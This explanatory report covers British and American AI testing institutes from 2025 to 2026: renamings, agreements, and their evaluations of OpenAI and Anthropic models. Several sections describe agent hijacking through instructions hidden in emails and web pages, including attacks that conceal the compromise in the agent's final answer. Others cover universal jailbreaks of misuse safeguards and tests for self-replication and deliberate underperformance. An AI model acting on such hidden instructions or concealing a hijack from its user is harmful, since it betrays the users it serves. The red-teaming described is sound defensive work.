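- It would look for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI, especially where American infrastructure relied on it.
- It would help the intelligence agencies to collect and share information on foreign frontier projects that might affect national security.

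The plan also brought back research that Lutnick's statement had left out. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, would start a programme with the National Science Foundation, with CAISI in a supporting role. The programme would cover interpretability (working out why a model gives a particular answer), ways to keep AI systems under control, and resistance to deliberate attacks. CAISI would also take part in a hackathon in which academics tested AI systems for security flaws and for how well people could control them.

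CAISI's other tasks would have taken up a good deal of staff time without producing tests of new models. It was to help write guidelines for agencies that wanted to run their own evaluations, and to host meetings on evaluation methods at least twice a year. It was also to contribute to security standards for data centres and plans for responding to AI incidents, and to help companies protect their AI work from hackers and insiders.

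The White House presented all of these as "recommended policy actions", with no budget for CAISI. It urged federal agencies, including CAISI, to recruit leading AI researchers while NIST was losing hundreds of employees. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) was "particularly excited" about the section on national security evaluations but warned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. The plan did not name the British institute or any other foreign institute as a testing partner. It asked for cooperation with allies mainly on export controls and the sale of American technology.

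### The same mission or new priorities?

After the June announcement, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for public-interest AI policy, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement published by MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He pointed to the center's focus on security flaws, model evaluation, and risks from both American and foreign systems. When the British institute was renamed in February, he had similarly said that its title might change "but the work needs to go on" (MacKenzie, in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*). Between the two announcements, he had called the reported cuts at NIST "a gift to China", so he may have welcomed the June change partly because he had expected worse.

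Paulo Carvão, a technology policy fellow at Harvard and former IBM executive, became more critical over the following month. On 4 June, Carvão (2025) wrote that the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". He accepted that CAISI kept some of the old objectives and thought it well placed to develop standards with industry. But he worried that security covers the technical and operational side of AI, while safety can extend to its effects on people and society. He also wanted Congress to authorise CAISI permanently and define its mission in law, which would have made it harder for a commerce secretary to rewrite what a predecessor had set up.

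In July 2025, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka argued in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* that the government had replaced a vision based on long-term risk and public accountability with one that put innovation, speed and competitiveness "above all". They wanted CAISI to preserve long-term safety research and to give academics and the public a say in its standards. Their analysis of the 10,068 public comments submitted for the Action Plan found that close to 94% of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of submissions from big technology companies favoured "accelerationism", the view that AI development should go faster with fewer restraints.

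Carson's reading fits the institute's testing, since CAISI kept the evaluations of cyber and biological risk and the voluntary agreements that made them possible. But Lutnick also presented the institute as a service to American industry and gave it a job in trade diplomacy, which supports Carvão's reading of its purpose. Carvão and colleagues went too far in claiming that speed now came before everything else, because a government with that priority would be unlikely to have asked its testers to look for weapons risks in American companies' best models. The Action Plan, published three weeks after their article, partly met their request for long-term research with a programme on interpretability and control.

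Funding was a weak point in both readings. Carson said lawmakers still had to give CAISI enough resources and authority. His organisation noted that the president's budget proposal would maintain funding for AI research, but Axios had reported in May that the administration wanted to cut NIST's overall budget.

### The two remits compared

By the end of July 2025, both institutes had new names and new published plans. The British column below draws on the February ministerial announcements and the May research agenda, and the American column draws on Lutnick's statement and the Action Plan.

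| Function | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud, child abuse images and other crime | Yes, with a dedicated team | Not listed |
| Loss of human control | Yes, including tests for self-replication and deliberate underperformance | Not in Lutnick's statement; supporting role in research on control |
| Effects on society | Yes, including persuasion, emotional reliance and jobs | Not listed |
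| Bias | No longer a focus | "Ideological bias"; censorship in Chinese models |
| Technical standards | A smaller part of its work | A main function |
| Foreign AI | Tests models from any country | Tests adversaries' models; also studies their adoption and international competition |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| International role | Works with the network of institutes | Opposes "burdensome" foreign rules; seeks American dominance of standards |

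The first two rows matter most for the partnership because cyber and biological misuse had been the core of the joint tests, and both governments kept them after the renamings. Both also listed chemical weapons, which the published joint tests had not covered, so the institutes' stated priorities on misuse overlapped slightly more than before.

Outside those subjects, the two institutes had less to do together. The British institute continued its research on AI's effects on society and on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. CAISI's functions included nothing on society, and the Action Plan assigned the study of AI's effect on jobs to the Labor Department and the government's statistical agencies. CAISI had far more to do than the British institute on standards and on rival countries' AI. Both institutes could test a Chinese model for hacking skills, but a joint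 test for censorship would have been awkward for the British, whose ministers had just said that their institute would not focus on freedom of speech.

CAISI's task of resisting foreign regulation could bring it into conflict with UK AISI. In 2025 that risk was mostly theoretical, because UK AISI had no legal powers. But if Parliament ever required American developers to submit models to UK AISI, CAISI might have to oppose the law that gave its partner access. Even without such a law, a joint report that exposed serious weaknesses in an American model could strengthen the case for regulation in the UK or EU, which might make CAISI more careful about what it published. Standards could also cause friction, because a test method that the two countries develop together does not obviously serve American "dominance". In September, however, NIST (2025) reported that CAISI and UK AISI were still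 working towards best practices in measurement and standards for AI models.

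## Testing by both institutes under their new names, 2025 to spring 2026

The two institutes kept working together through both renamings on the security of AI agents, which can use tools such as an email account or a web browser. They first published shared work on agents in January 2025, and their staff co-wrote a research paper on the subject in March 2026. Between those dates, both institutes tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They seem to have run most of these tests separately, and they published much less about the results than in 2024.

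### Hijacking AI agents

An agent receives its user's instructions and the material it reads, such as emails and web pages, as a single input. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in that material to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for.

US AISI began with AgentDojo, a public set of tests from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel, Slack messaging and banking. In each trial, the agent has a legitimate task but comes across data containing an attack, which succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. The agent ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in the first joint test. That model was among the most resistant to the attacks already in AgentDojo.

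The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from both institutes then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the three settings they weren't designed for. The low success rate of known attacks was therefore a poor guide to how the model would cope with a determined attacker.

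CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports these results. American staff also gave the attacker more damaging goals, such as running a malicious program on the user's computer or copying the user's files in bulk. Over a sample of five goals, attacks worked 57% of the time on average at the first attempt and 80% when testers could try each one 25 times.

The NIST page is dated 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump took office, but it credits CAISI and the "AI Security Institute", names that did not exist then. NIST probably added them later, since it last updated the page in December 2025. In August 2025, NIST's entry for the accompanying code in the US government's data catalogue, titled *AgentDojo-Inspect*, still credited the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Anyone who counts CAISI's output from its website could mistake work from the last week of the Biden administration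 for work done under Trump.

US AISI made its version of AgentDojo compatible with Inspect, the British institute's testing software, and published the code. The benchmark is now in a British government collection of ready-made tests. Its page there, Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, says US AISI extended the benchmark as part of a joint exercise. Shared code is a more durable form of cooperation than a joint report, because either institute can keep using it without a new decision by the other.

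### Two public contests

The next shared project took place between the two renamings. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a contest in which members of the public tried to make anonymous AI agents break their rules. UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind funded the $171,800 in prizes. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* assigned experts from both institutes to calibrate the automated judges and decide appeals. The American role was small, but the contest opened five days after the dismissals at NIST, when the future of US AISI was in serious doubt.

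Staff from both renamed institutes worked on a study of a later Gray Swan contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to hijack agents running on 13 models. In one of the contest's 41 scenarios, the agent was checking a user's email, and the attacker wanted it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. To succeed, an attacker usually also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing that anything had gone wrong, because most users look only at that answer.

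Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In all, 8,648 attempts succeeded, about 3% of the total. The real-world risk could be lower, because contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But they had only one turn, so the results don't cover attackers who adapt to an agent's replies.

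UK AISI helped sponsor the contest and design the scenarios. CAISI became involved later and contributed to the methods of analysis, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Three of the paper's authors are from CAISI and two are from UK AISI. Both institutes receive the full data, whereas each developer gets only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. The two governments therefore have more data than any of the companies on how the leading models compare.

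The contest comes close to a joint test in the sense used for the 2024 evaluations, since staff of both institutes co-wrote the paper. But Gray Swan ran it, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were also co-authors, so it was a wider industry collaboration in which the two institutes took part.

Agent security was also a politically safe subject for both institutes. It fit the British emphasis on safeguards and the "demonstrable risks" in Howard Lutnick's statement on CAISI, and it required no position on bias or freedom of speech. CAISI included hijacking tests in its own evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones. In a January 2026 notice on agent security (Federal Register, 2026), NIST cited the research by CAISI's staff as having demonstrated the danger.

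### What OpenAI reported in September 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes more precisely who did what.

CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a browser and a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI published its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) on 17 July, six weeks after Lutnick had renamed the institute. CAISI's staff used early access to the product to learn how it worked, and they attacked the version that OpenAI then released.

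The testers found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. At first, the testers thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, the subject of the January research, and got an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it but did not say how long the released product had been exposed.

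UK AISI had a different task. From May 2025, its staff tried to get round OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and in GPT-5, which came out in August. They were looking above all for universal jailbreaks, meaning single techniques that defeat the safeguards across a whole range of forbidden requests. OpenAI gave them:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet released;
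- "helpful-only" versions of its models, with some of the usual restrictions removed;
- its internal policy on biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the monitoring models that check conversations for danger;
- test conditions in which it switched off particular protections and its system for banning accounts.

UK AISI repeatedly attacked a prototype, with OpenAI strengthening it after each round, and the two met about once a week. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others to change how it enforced its policies or to retrain its automated filters. OpenAI did not say how long these fixes took.

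Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, a news report from the time of the release, gives a smaller number, saying that UK AISI found seven universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI patched them all before release. The two figures are compatible, since the higher one also covers GPT-5 and counts reports of every kind. Transformer's writer called the fixes the first case he knew of in which a government body had directly made a model safer.

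OpenAI said that UK AISI considered the safeguards much stronger by the end. Finding a universal attack on the full system now took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have got an ordinary user banned. The British testers had privileges that no criminal would have, so the number of weaknesses they found doesn't reliably show how often real attacks would succeed. Their finding that attacks became harder is more useful, although it is public only through OpenAI's account.

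### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that each institute tested several versions of the company's "constitutional classifiers", which detect and block attempts to misuse a model. The institutes ran these tests on models including Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 before the models were released, and continued to find weaknesses afterward.

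Their access was similar to what OpenAI had given the British institute. They could use models at every level of protection, from none to full, and read internal documents on the safeguards' design and known flaws. They could also see the scores that the filters gave to each attempt, so they knew at once whether an attack was getting closer to succeeding. During critical periods, they were in daily contact with the company.

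Anthropic described five kinds of result. It repaired one group of weaknesses, and it redesigned the structure of its safeguards after another discovery because a patch would have fixed only one example of a wider problem. It did not say how many weaknesses were found in total or how long the repairs took. It credited every discovery to "government red-teamers" or to both institutes together, so readers cannot tell how much CAISI and UK AISI each contributed.

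Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.1 in August, so the Americans tested the first as US AISI and the second as CAISI. These two tests come closest to showing how the American renaming affected access. Anthropic mentioned no interruption, and described a relationship that had grown over the past year from initial consultations into continuous testing.

### Partners or parallel testers?

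The governments described this work as cooperation between the two institutes. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says CAISI completed the research "in partnership with" the British institute. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the British institute's successful work with CAISI showed the value of a "UK-US partnership on AI security". Both notices are only a few paragraphs long and refer readers to the companies' websites for the findings.

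The companies' accounts give limited support to the claim that the institutes worked as partners. At OpenAI, the US institute looked for security flaws in a product while the UK institute tested safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI did not describe either as using the other's results. At Anthropic, both institutes examined the same filters, but each did its own evaluation under "respective agreements". The institutes may well have divided the work in advance, which would be a sensible use of two small teams, and they may also have shared findings privately. Nothing published shows them planning a common set of tests, as they had for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

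### Which models did both test?

The main public source on later tests is the system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. The table combines OpenAI's system cards with the two companies' September 2025 accounts. In the last column, "not stated" means the developer did not make the arrangement clear.

| Model | US AISI or CAISI | UK AISI | Joint or parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
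| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Safeguards, before release | Safeguards, before release | Not stated |
| ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) | Product security, with early access; attacks on the released version | Biological safeguards, before release | Parallel |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | Safeguards, before release | Safeguards, before release | Not stated |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Biology, date not stated | Biological safeguards, before release | Parallel |
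| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Cyber, date not stated | Cyber, date not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) | Not stated | Cyber, date not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | Biology and cyber, before release | Cyber and cyber safeguards, before release | Parallel |

Several entries rest on inference. The system card for GPT-5.5 compares CAISI's findings with GPT-5 in biology and with GPT-5.3-Codex in cyber, so CAISI had presumably tested those models at some point. The card also gives UK AISI's results for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. But OpenAI named only the security company Irregular in the section on outside cyber tests in GPT-5.4's own card, so UK AISI either tested the model after its release or tested it beforehand and wasn't mentioned in that section. Similarly, OpenAI credited the outside tests of GPT-5's biological and cyber capabilities to two private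 organisations, SecureBio and Pattern Labs. An institute's absence from part of a system card is therefore weak evidence that it did not test the model.

All seven models come from the two companies that signed agreements with US AISI in 2024, and the pattern may be different at Google, xAI or Meta. The table's last entry for Anthropic is from August 2025. Developers may also give little detail about testing. For example, Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments listed both institutes among its outside testers but didn't say which models they had examined.

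### GPT-5.5, tested twice

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case of both institutes, under their new names, testing the same model before its release. OpenAI gave each institute a near-final version and another that refused fewer requests. Their results appear in separate notes in the system card.

In its brief biology note, CAISI reports working with other parts of the US government to examine whether the model could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security. Its staff saw no broad increase in dangerous capability over the helpful-only version of GPT-5. In its cyber note, CAISI reports that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on a set of hacking challenges and on a test of finding vulnerabilities. Human experts who probed it by hand saw a "marginal" improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex. Neither note gives a score or the number of tasks.

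In the more detailed British note, GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in five attempts on 90.5% of UK AISI's hardest short hacking tasks, against 71.4% for GPT-5.4. The margins of error are 12.9 and 19.8 percentage points, so the ranges overlap and the size of the improvement is uncertain. GPT-5.5 also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, and neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-5.3-Codex had completed it. GPT-5.5 failed on a separate simulation of an industrial control system.

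UK AISI concluded that the model might be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. It cautioned that its simulations lack active defenders and many features of real networks.

CAISI's word "marginal" sounds less worrying on its own than the British conclusion. The two findings are compatible, because CAISI's experts tested particular skills while the British simulation required the model to link many steps together. But OpenAI published them one after the other without comment. The institutes had worked together on interpreting their results in 2024, and a joint report would have given them a chance to explain the difference.

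UK AISI also tested the safeguards meant to stop criminals from using GPT-5.5 for hacking. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that defeated the safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then made several changes, but UK AISI could not check whether the final version worked because the configuration OpenAI sent it was faulty. OpenAI reported that the final version blocked all the verified serious attacks from other outside testers, but that does not show whether UK AISI's jailbreak would still have worked.

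### From joint reports to company documents

Both institutes kept testing OpenAI's models during these 15 months, including ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and GPT-5.5 in 2026. For Anthropic, the evidence here only runs to September 2025. This is a good deal of continuity, given that US AISI had seemed close to collapse in February 2025. The form of publication may have changed, with short notes in company documents replacing long joint reports.

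The second half is largely right about tests of new commercial models. The institutes do not seem to have published a joint technical report like the one on o1 for any of the seven models in the table. Anthropic gave all third-party assessments about one page in its card for Claude Opus 4, which runs to more than 120 pages, and less than a page in the much shorter card for Opus 4.1.

The claim is too broad, though, if it is applied to everything the institutes published. The hijacking paper published in March 2026 is long and has staff from both institutes among its authors, and the AI Security Institute later published a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The institutes still published together, but they no longer published detailed joint reports on American companies' new models.

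The American renaming is unlikely to have ended the long reports. The last one came out in December 2024, and the institutes had already tested Claude Opus 4 without producing another when Lutnick announced the new name in June 2025. The change of administration and the British renaming both came early enough that they could have played a part. But UK AISI continued to release detailed results through OpenAI's system card, so a new British policy of secrecy seems unlikely.

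The subject of the tests may explain more. In 2024 the institutes mostly measured what models could do, whereas much of the work published in 2025 involved breaking safeguards that millions of people were about to rely on, and detailed reports on such weaknesses could help attackers. This explanation has limits, because the 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet also covered safeguards, and CAISI published no scores with its GPT-5.5 results even though it was measuring capability.

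### The cost to outsiders

The most obvious loss is detail. The scores in the 2024 reports let outsiders notice problems, such as the conflicting figures for o1's hacking skills. Nobody can find such errors in a statement that one model outperformed its predecessors. The loss is greater on the American side, since UK AISI's note on GPT-5.5 includes scores, margins of error and the computing limits the institute set. The older reports also had gaps, notably the missing British biology results.

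Outsiders also lost a version of the results published independently of the developer. OpenAI left the government findings out of its own report on o1, but this did little harm because the institutes released them separately. When the institutes send readers to a company's website instead, the company decides what to include and how to phrase it. Anthropic, for example, did not give the number of weaknesses.

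Companies do publish some unfavorable test results. OpenAI disclosed that UK AISI experts had broken GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours and that the institute had been unable to confirm the fix. Readers still cannot know what else the institute told OpenAI.

### What the institutes may have gained

Under the new arrangement, the testers worked more closely with the people who could fix the flaws they found. UK AISI had months in 2025 to attack successive versions of the same safeguards, compared with a short window in 2024, and could see whether each fix had worked. OpenAI argued that ongoing testing of this kind can be more valuable than a single evaluation before a launch. The company has an obvious interest in that view, but the more than a dozen reports it recorded, and the fixes that followed, support it.

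Privacy probably made both sides franker. A developer is more willing to risk showing outsiders the reasoning of its monitoring systems or its list of known flaws if it does not expect them to appear in a government report. Testers can describe a weakness precisely if only the developer will see the description. There is no public evidence that either company made access conditional on silence. But access was voluntary in both countries, so an institute that embarrassed a company might have had more trouble getting its next model.

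Testing can be fast and frank even if the institutes publish their findings afterwards. Security researchers commonly report a flaw in private, wait for the repair and then publish. OpenAI followed the same order when it described CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent some weeks after the tests, when the flaws had already been fixed. The institutes could have done the same in a joint report, giving the number of weaknesses, their severity and the time each repair took, without explaining how to exploit any of them.

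## What written agreement governed the cooperation after the renamings

When the institutes tested Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025, the 2024 memorandum was the only published agreement between their governments on such testing. It probably stayed in force through both renamings, though neither government seems to have publicly confirmed this. In September 2025 the governments signed a wider technology deal with a clause on the institutes, but the United States suspended the deal within three months. The institutes kept working together. Each had its own voluntary agreements with AI companies, so their access to models had never depended on either document.

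### Was the 2024 memorandum still in force?

In March 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked what ministers were doing to strengthen the AI Security Institute's global partnerships. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for DSIT that the institute "has agreements in place" with CAISI, Singapore's institute and others to "formalize AI security co-operation", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Her reply is the closest thing to an official answer, but she did not name or date the agreement with CAISI.

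She could have meant the 2024 memorandum, the 2025 technology deal, or a later text that neither government has published. The technology deal is the least likely, because its AI part was reportedly stalled at the time. Her use of the name CAISI doesn't show which one she meant, since a minister would naturally use an institution's current name when referring to an older agreement.

The other evidence is indirect. The UK government's summary of the memorandum is labelled as published by the Sunak government, but not as withdrawn. The memorandum had also outlasted one change of ruling party, since Conservative ministers signed it and the institutes published both joint tests after Labour took office in July 2024. The review of Biden-era AI measures that President Trump ordered in January 2025 could have covered the memorandum, but no announcement ending the memorandum seems to have followed.

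The memorandum therefore probably still stands, but there is less reason to think it guided the institutes' daily work. Governments often let a memorandum fall out of use without ending it. The 2025 accounts of the institutes' work from both governments, OpenAI and Anthropic describe a partnership but don't cite the memorandum as its basis.

### The clause on the institutes in the Technology Prosperity Deal

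Trump and Prime Minister Keir Starmer signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain. It covers AI, nuclear energy, fusion and quantum technology. The full text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, lists the institutes last among its AI projects, after space research, exports of chips and data centres, and workforce training.

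Under this clause, the governments intend to advance the institutes' partnership "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". The phrase echoes "Security" in the British institute's new name and "Innovation" in the American one's. In the deal, the word "safety" appears only in the section on nuclear energy.

The table compares the clause and the deal's general terms with the published summary of the 2024 memorandum.

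| Subject | 2024 memorandum | Technology Prosperity Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A shared approach to evaluating models; at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model | Better understanding of "the most advanced model capabilities"; no joint test |
| Technical research | Joint research on AI safety | Not listed for the institutes |
| Standards and measurement | Work with other governments on standards for safety testing | Best practices in measurement and standards development |
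| Staff exchange | To be explored | Listed as an activity |
| Information sharing | Across the breadth of the institutes' work, within the limits of law and contracts | Not listed for the institutes |
| Partnerships with other countries | Similar partnerships to follow | Not listed for the institutes |
| Start | Immediate | Alongside "substantive progress" on a trade deal |
| Ending | No published terms | Written notice, taking effect after 180 days if the governments cannot agree a date |

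The clause is weaker on testing than the memorandum, but it does not rule out joint work. In the introduction to the AI section, the governments also said they would use their expertise in "metrology and evaluations" (metrology is the science of measurement). The institutes could hardly improve their understanding of advanced models without testing them, but they could test them separately, as they seem to have done with most new commercial models since the start of 2025. That pattern was already established when the leaders signed the deal, so the deal did not cause it.

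The deal's largest gap is that it has no term on sharing the results of model tests. Two governments that test separately learn much less from each other if they don't exchange results. Its section on research security provides for sharing information, but that information concerns threats to universities, laboratories and companies.

The 2025 clause gives standards and staff exchanges more prominence than the governments gave them in 2024. It lists measurement and standards first among the institutes' activities, whereas in 2024 one of the last items was that the governments wanted to work on standards with other countries. The change suits CAISI, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made voluntary standards one of its main functions. The governments were only exploring staff exchanges in 2024, and the 2025 clause lists them as an activity, although neither government seems to have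 announced that any staff had moved.

### An addition to the memorandum

The deal did not replace the 2024 memorandum. Its final provisions state that nothing in it is "intended to alter or affect any existing agreements" between the two governments. The governments are unlikely to have cancelled the memorandum by implication, even if a non-binding document does not count as an "agreement" for this purpose. They wanted to protect their existing agreements, and the clause that would have cancelled this one is about "advancing" a partnership they already had.

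The deal repeats the parts of the memorandum on staff and on understanding models, but does not mention the memorandum by name. If the memorandum was still in force, the institutes could rely on it for joint tests and information sharing. If it had lapsed without an announcement, they had no published commitment on either subject, because the deal covers neither.

The White House's announcement, *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), gives the clause a slightly different meaning by saying that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the institutes' partnership. The word "refocuses" is not in the signed text, but it fairly describes the move from safety research towards measurement and standards. However, the deal did nothing to strengthen the partnership on information sharing.

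Britain's later agreements with other countries show that its government still wanted the missing terms in writing. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed a memorandum on sharing information about frontier models, evaluation methods and research findings, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks*. In October Britain and Canada renewed the partnership they had announced in May 2024, a month after the American memorandum. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) includes better arrangements for sharing information, regular technical exchanges and possible "coordinated evaluation activities".

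Different names did not prevent the UK's renewal with Canada, whose institute still had "Safety" in its name. There seems to be no similar renewal with the United States. The US government may have been less interested in such terms, or both sides may have thought the 2024 memorandum already covered them.

### The United States suspends the deal

The Technology Prosperity Deal would take effect only as the two countries made progress on a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal of May 2025, in which the United States had agreed in principle to lower tariffs on some British goods. A dispute over food or taxes could therefore hold up the clause on AI testing.

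British officials confirmed on 15 December 2025 that the United States had suspended the technology deal the week before, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Michael West Media's *US suspends technology deal with Britain* (2025). The next day Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, wrote on X that Britain must make "substantial progress" in trade talks before the deal could resume (The Straits Times' *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal*). China Daily's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025) quotes a statement, apparently the same one, that cites Section III of the deal, which contains the trade condition.

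American officials were frustrated with British rules on food and industrial goods, which they saw as trade barriers. *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025), a Reuters report published by ARY News, also lists Britain's approach to digital regulation among their complaints. None of the reported complaints concerned AI testing, the British institute or its new name.

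The British government said it wanted to resume work "as quickly as possible". Peter Kyle, who had renamed the British institute when he was Technology Secretary, was by then Business and Trade Secretary. He had been in Washington for trade talks the week before.

In February 2026 the two governments tentatively restarted work on the deal, beginning with civil nuclear technology and plans for a fusion summit, according to the Financial Times. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (CNA, *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*). The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti summarized the Financial Times article at greater length in *СМИ* (2026). According to that summary, British officials had opened technology talks with Kratsios, but the AI and quantum parts of the deal were not progressing, and sources called the revived arrangement fragile.

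Trade disputes were still holding up the tech deal in the autumn. Trump had threatened 100% tariffs on countries with digital taxes, and Britain has a 2% tax on what large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. Ventura (2026) reported in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* that London had indicated in August it might reconsider the tax. By late October, Kirkwood (2026) described the deal's revival in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* as still "partial", with the disputes over the tax and online safety rules unresolved.

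The two countries could still agree on AI in other areas. In September 2026 they announced a defence partnership on AI and autonomous systems, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). The partnership is between a taskforce in the British defence ministry and the Pentagon's AI office, so it did little to address the gap in written agreements between the testing institutes.

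### Did the institutes stop working together?

There is no sign that the two institutes stopped working together after the suspension. Staff of both co-wrote a paper on agent hijacking published in March 2026, three months after the suspension, and in July the AI Security Institute published its joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Lloyd's answer in the Lords, also given after the suspension, refers to the agreement with CAISI in the present tense.

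The institutes lost little when the deal was suspended, because it had created no legal obligations and committed neither government to spend money. The main loss was probably political attention. The governments had planned a working group of ministers within six months of the deal taking effect, and formal talks on progress every year. They could have used those meetings to settle a dispute between the institutes or push through a staff exchange. Private contacts may also have become less frequent, but published work can't show whether they did.

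### The international network drops "Safety"

The institutes also met through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten members, including Japan, Canada, Kenya and the European Union, formed in November 2024. In the first week of December 2025, shortly before the American suspension, the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change and Britain's new role as Network Coordinator.

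The British government attributed the network's new name to its "evolving priorities" and did not mention American wishes. The network's two most prominent institutes had both already removed "Safety" from their own names, so keeping the word in the network's name would have been awkward. The new name also fits the clause in the Technology Prosperity Deal, which puts measurement and standards first. American influence is therefore plausible, though nobody involved seems to have confirmed it.

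The two governments described the group differently. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said its mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress". NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that CAISI will keep advocating for US interests.

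Both countries also claimed some credit for the network. NIST says CAISI founded it in November 2024, when CAISI was still called US AISI, while the AI Security Institute calls it a network "we helped launch". The British press release doesn't mention that CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST's account doesn't mention Britain's role as coordinator.

These differences did not prevent technical work. In February 2026 the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated evaluations, in which software runs and scores the tests. NIST said that the consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work, including draft guidance on benchmarks. In July members met again in Seoul and completed their first guide to best practice, meant for outside organisations that test AI models. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in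 AI measurement* (2026) lists its subjects:

- setting the aims of an evaluation and choosing suitable benchmarks;
- making results comparable, both in how the model produces its answers and in how testers score them;
- adjusting the set-up until the model shows what it can really do;
- keeping logs and finding faults.

The guide builds on a NIST publication, AI 800-2. The two governments had listed this kind of work on measurement and standards for their institutes in the Technology Prosperity Deal, and the network allowed it to continue while the deal was stalled. Canada's institute contributed an essay arguing that testers should be as open as possible about evaluation methods and withhold only dangerous material, such as data on weapons and details of how to break safeguards. The network has therefore helped members agree on how to test, but its published work gives them no right to see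 one another's results or to obtain a model from a developer.

### The company agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had made new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as research. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not been released. Developers often gave it versions of their models with weakened or missing safeguards.

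The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Biden's 2024 security memorandum had called for "unclassified" tests, so the change brings CAISI closer to the security agencies. Experts from across the American government can take part in evaluations and comment on them through the TRAINS Taskforce. Classified work could make sharing with Britain harder, because CAISI would need both the company's consent and permission to pass on secret findings. But the two countries have long exchanged intelligence, and Lloyd said that UK AISI works "particularly closely" with Britain's security partners on AI capabilities.

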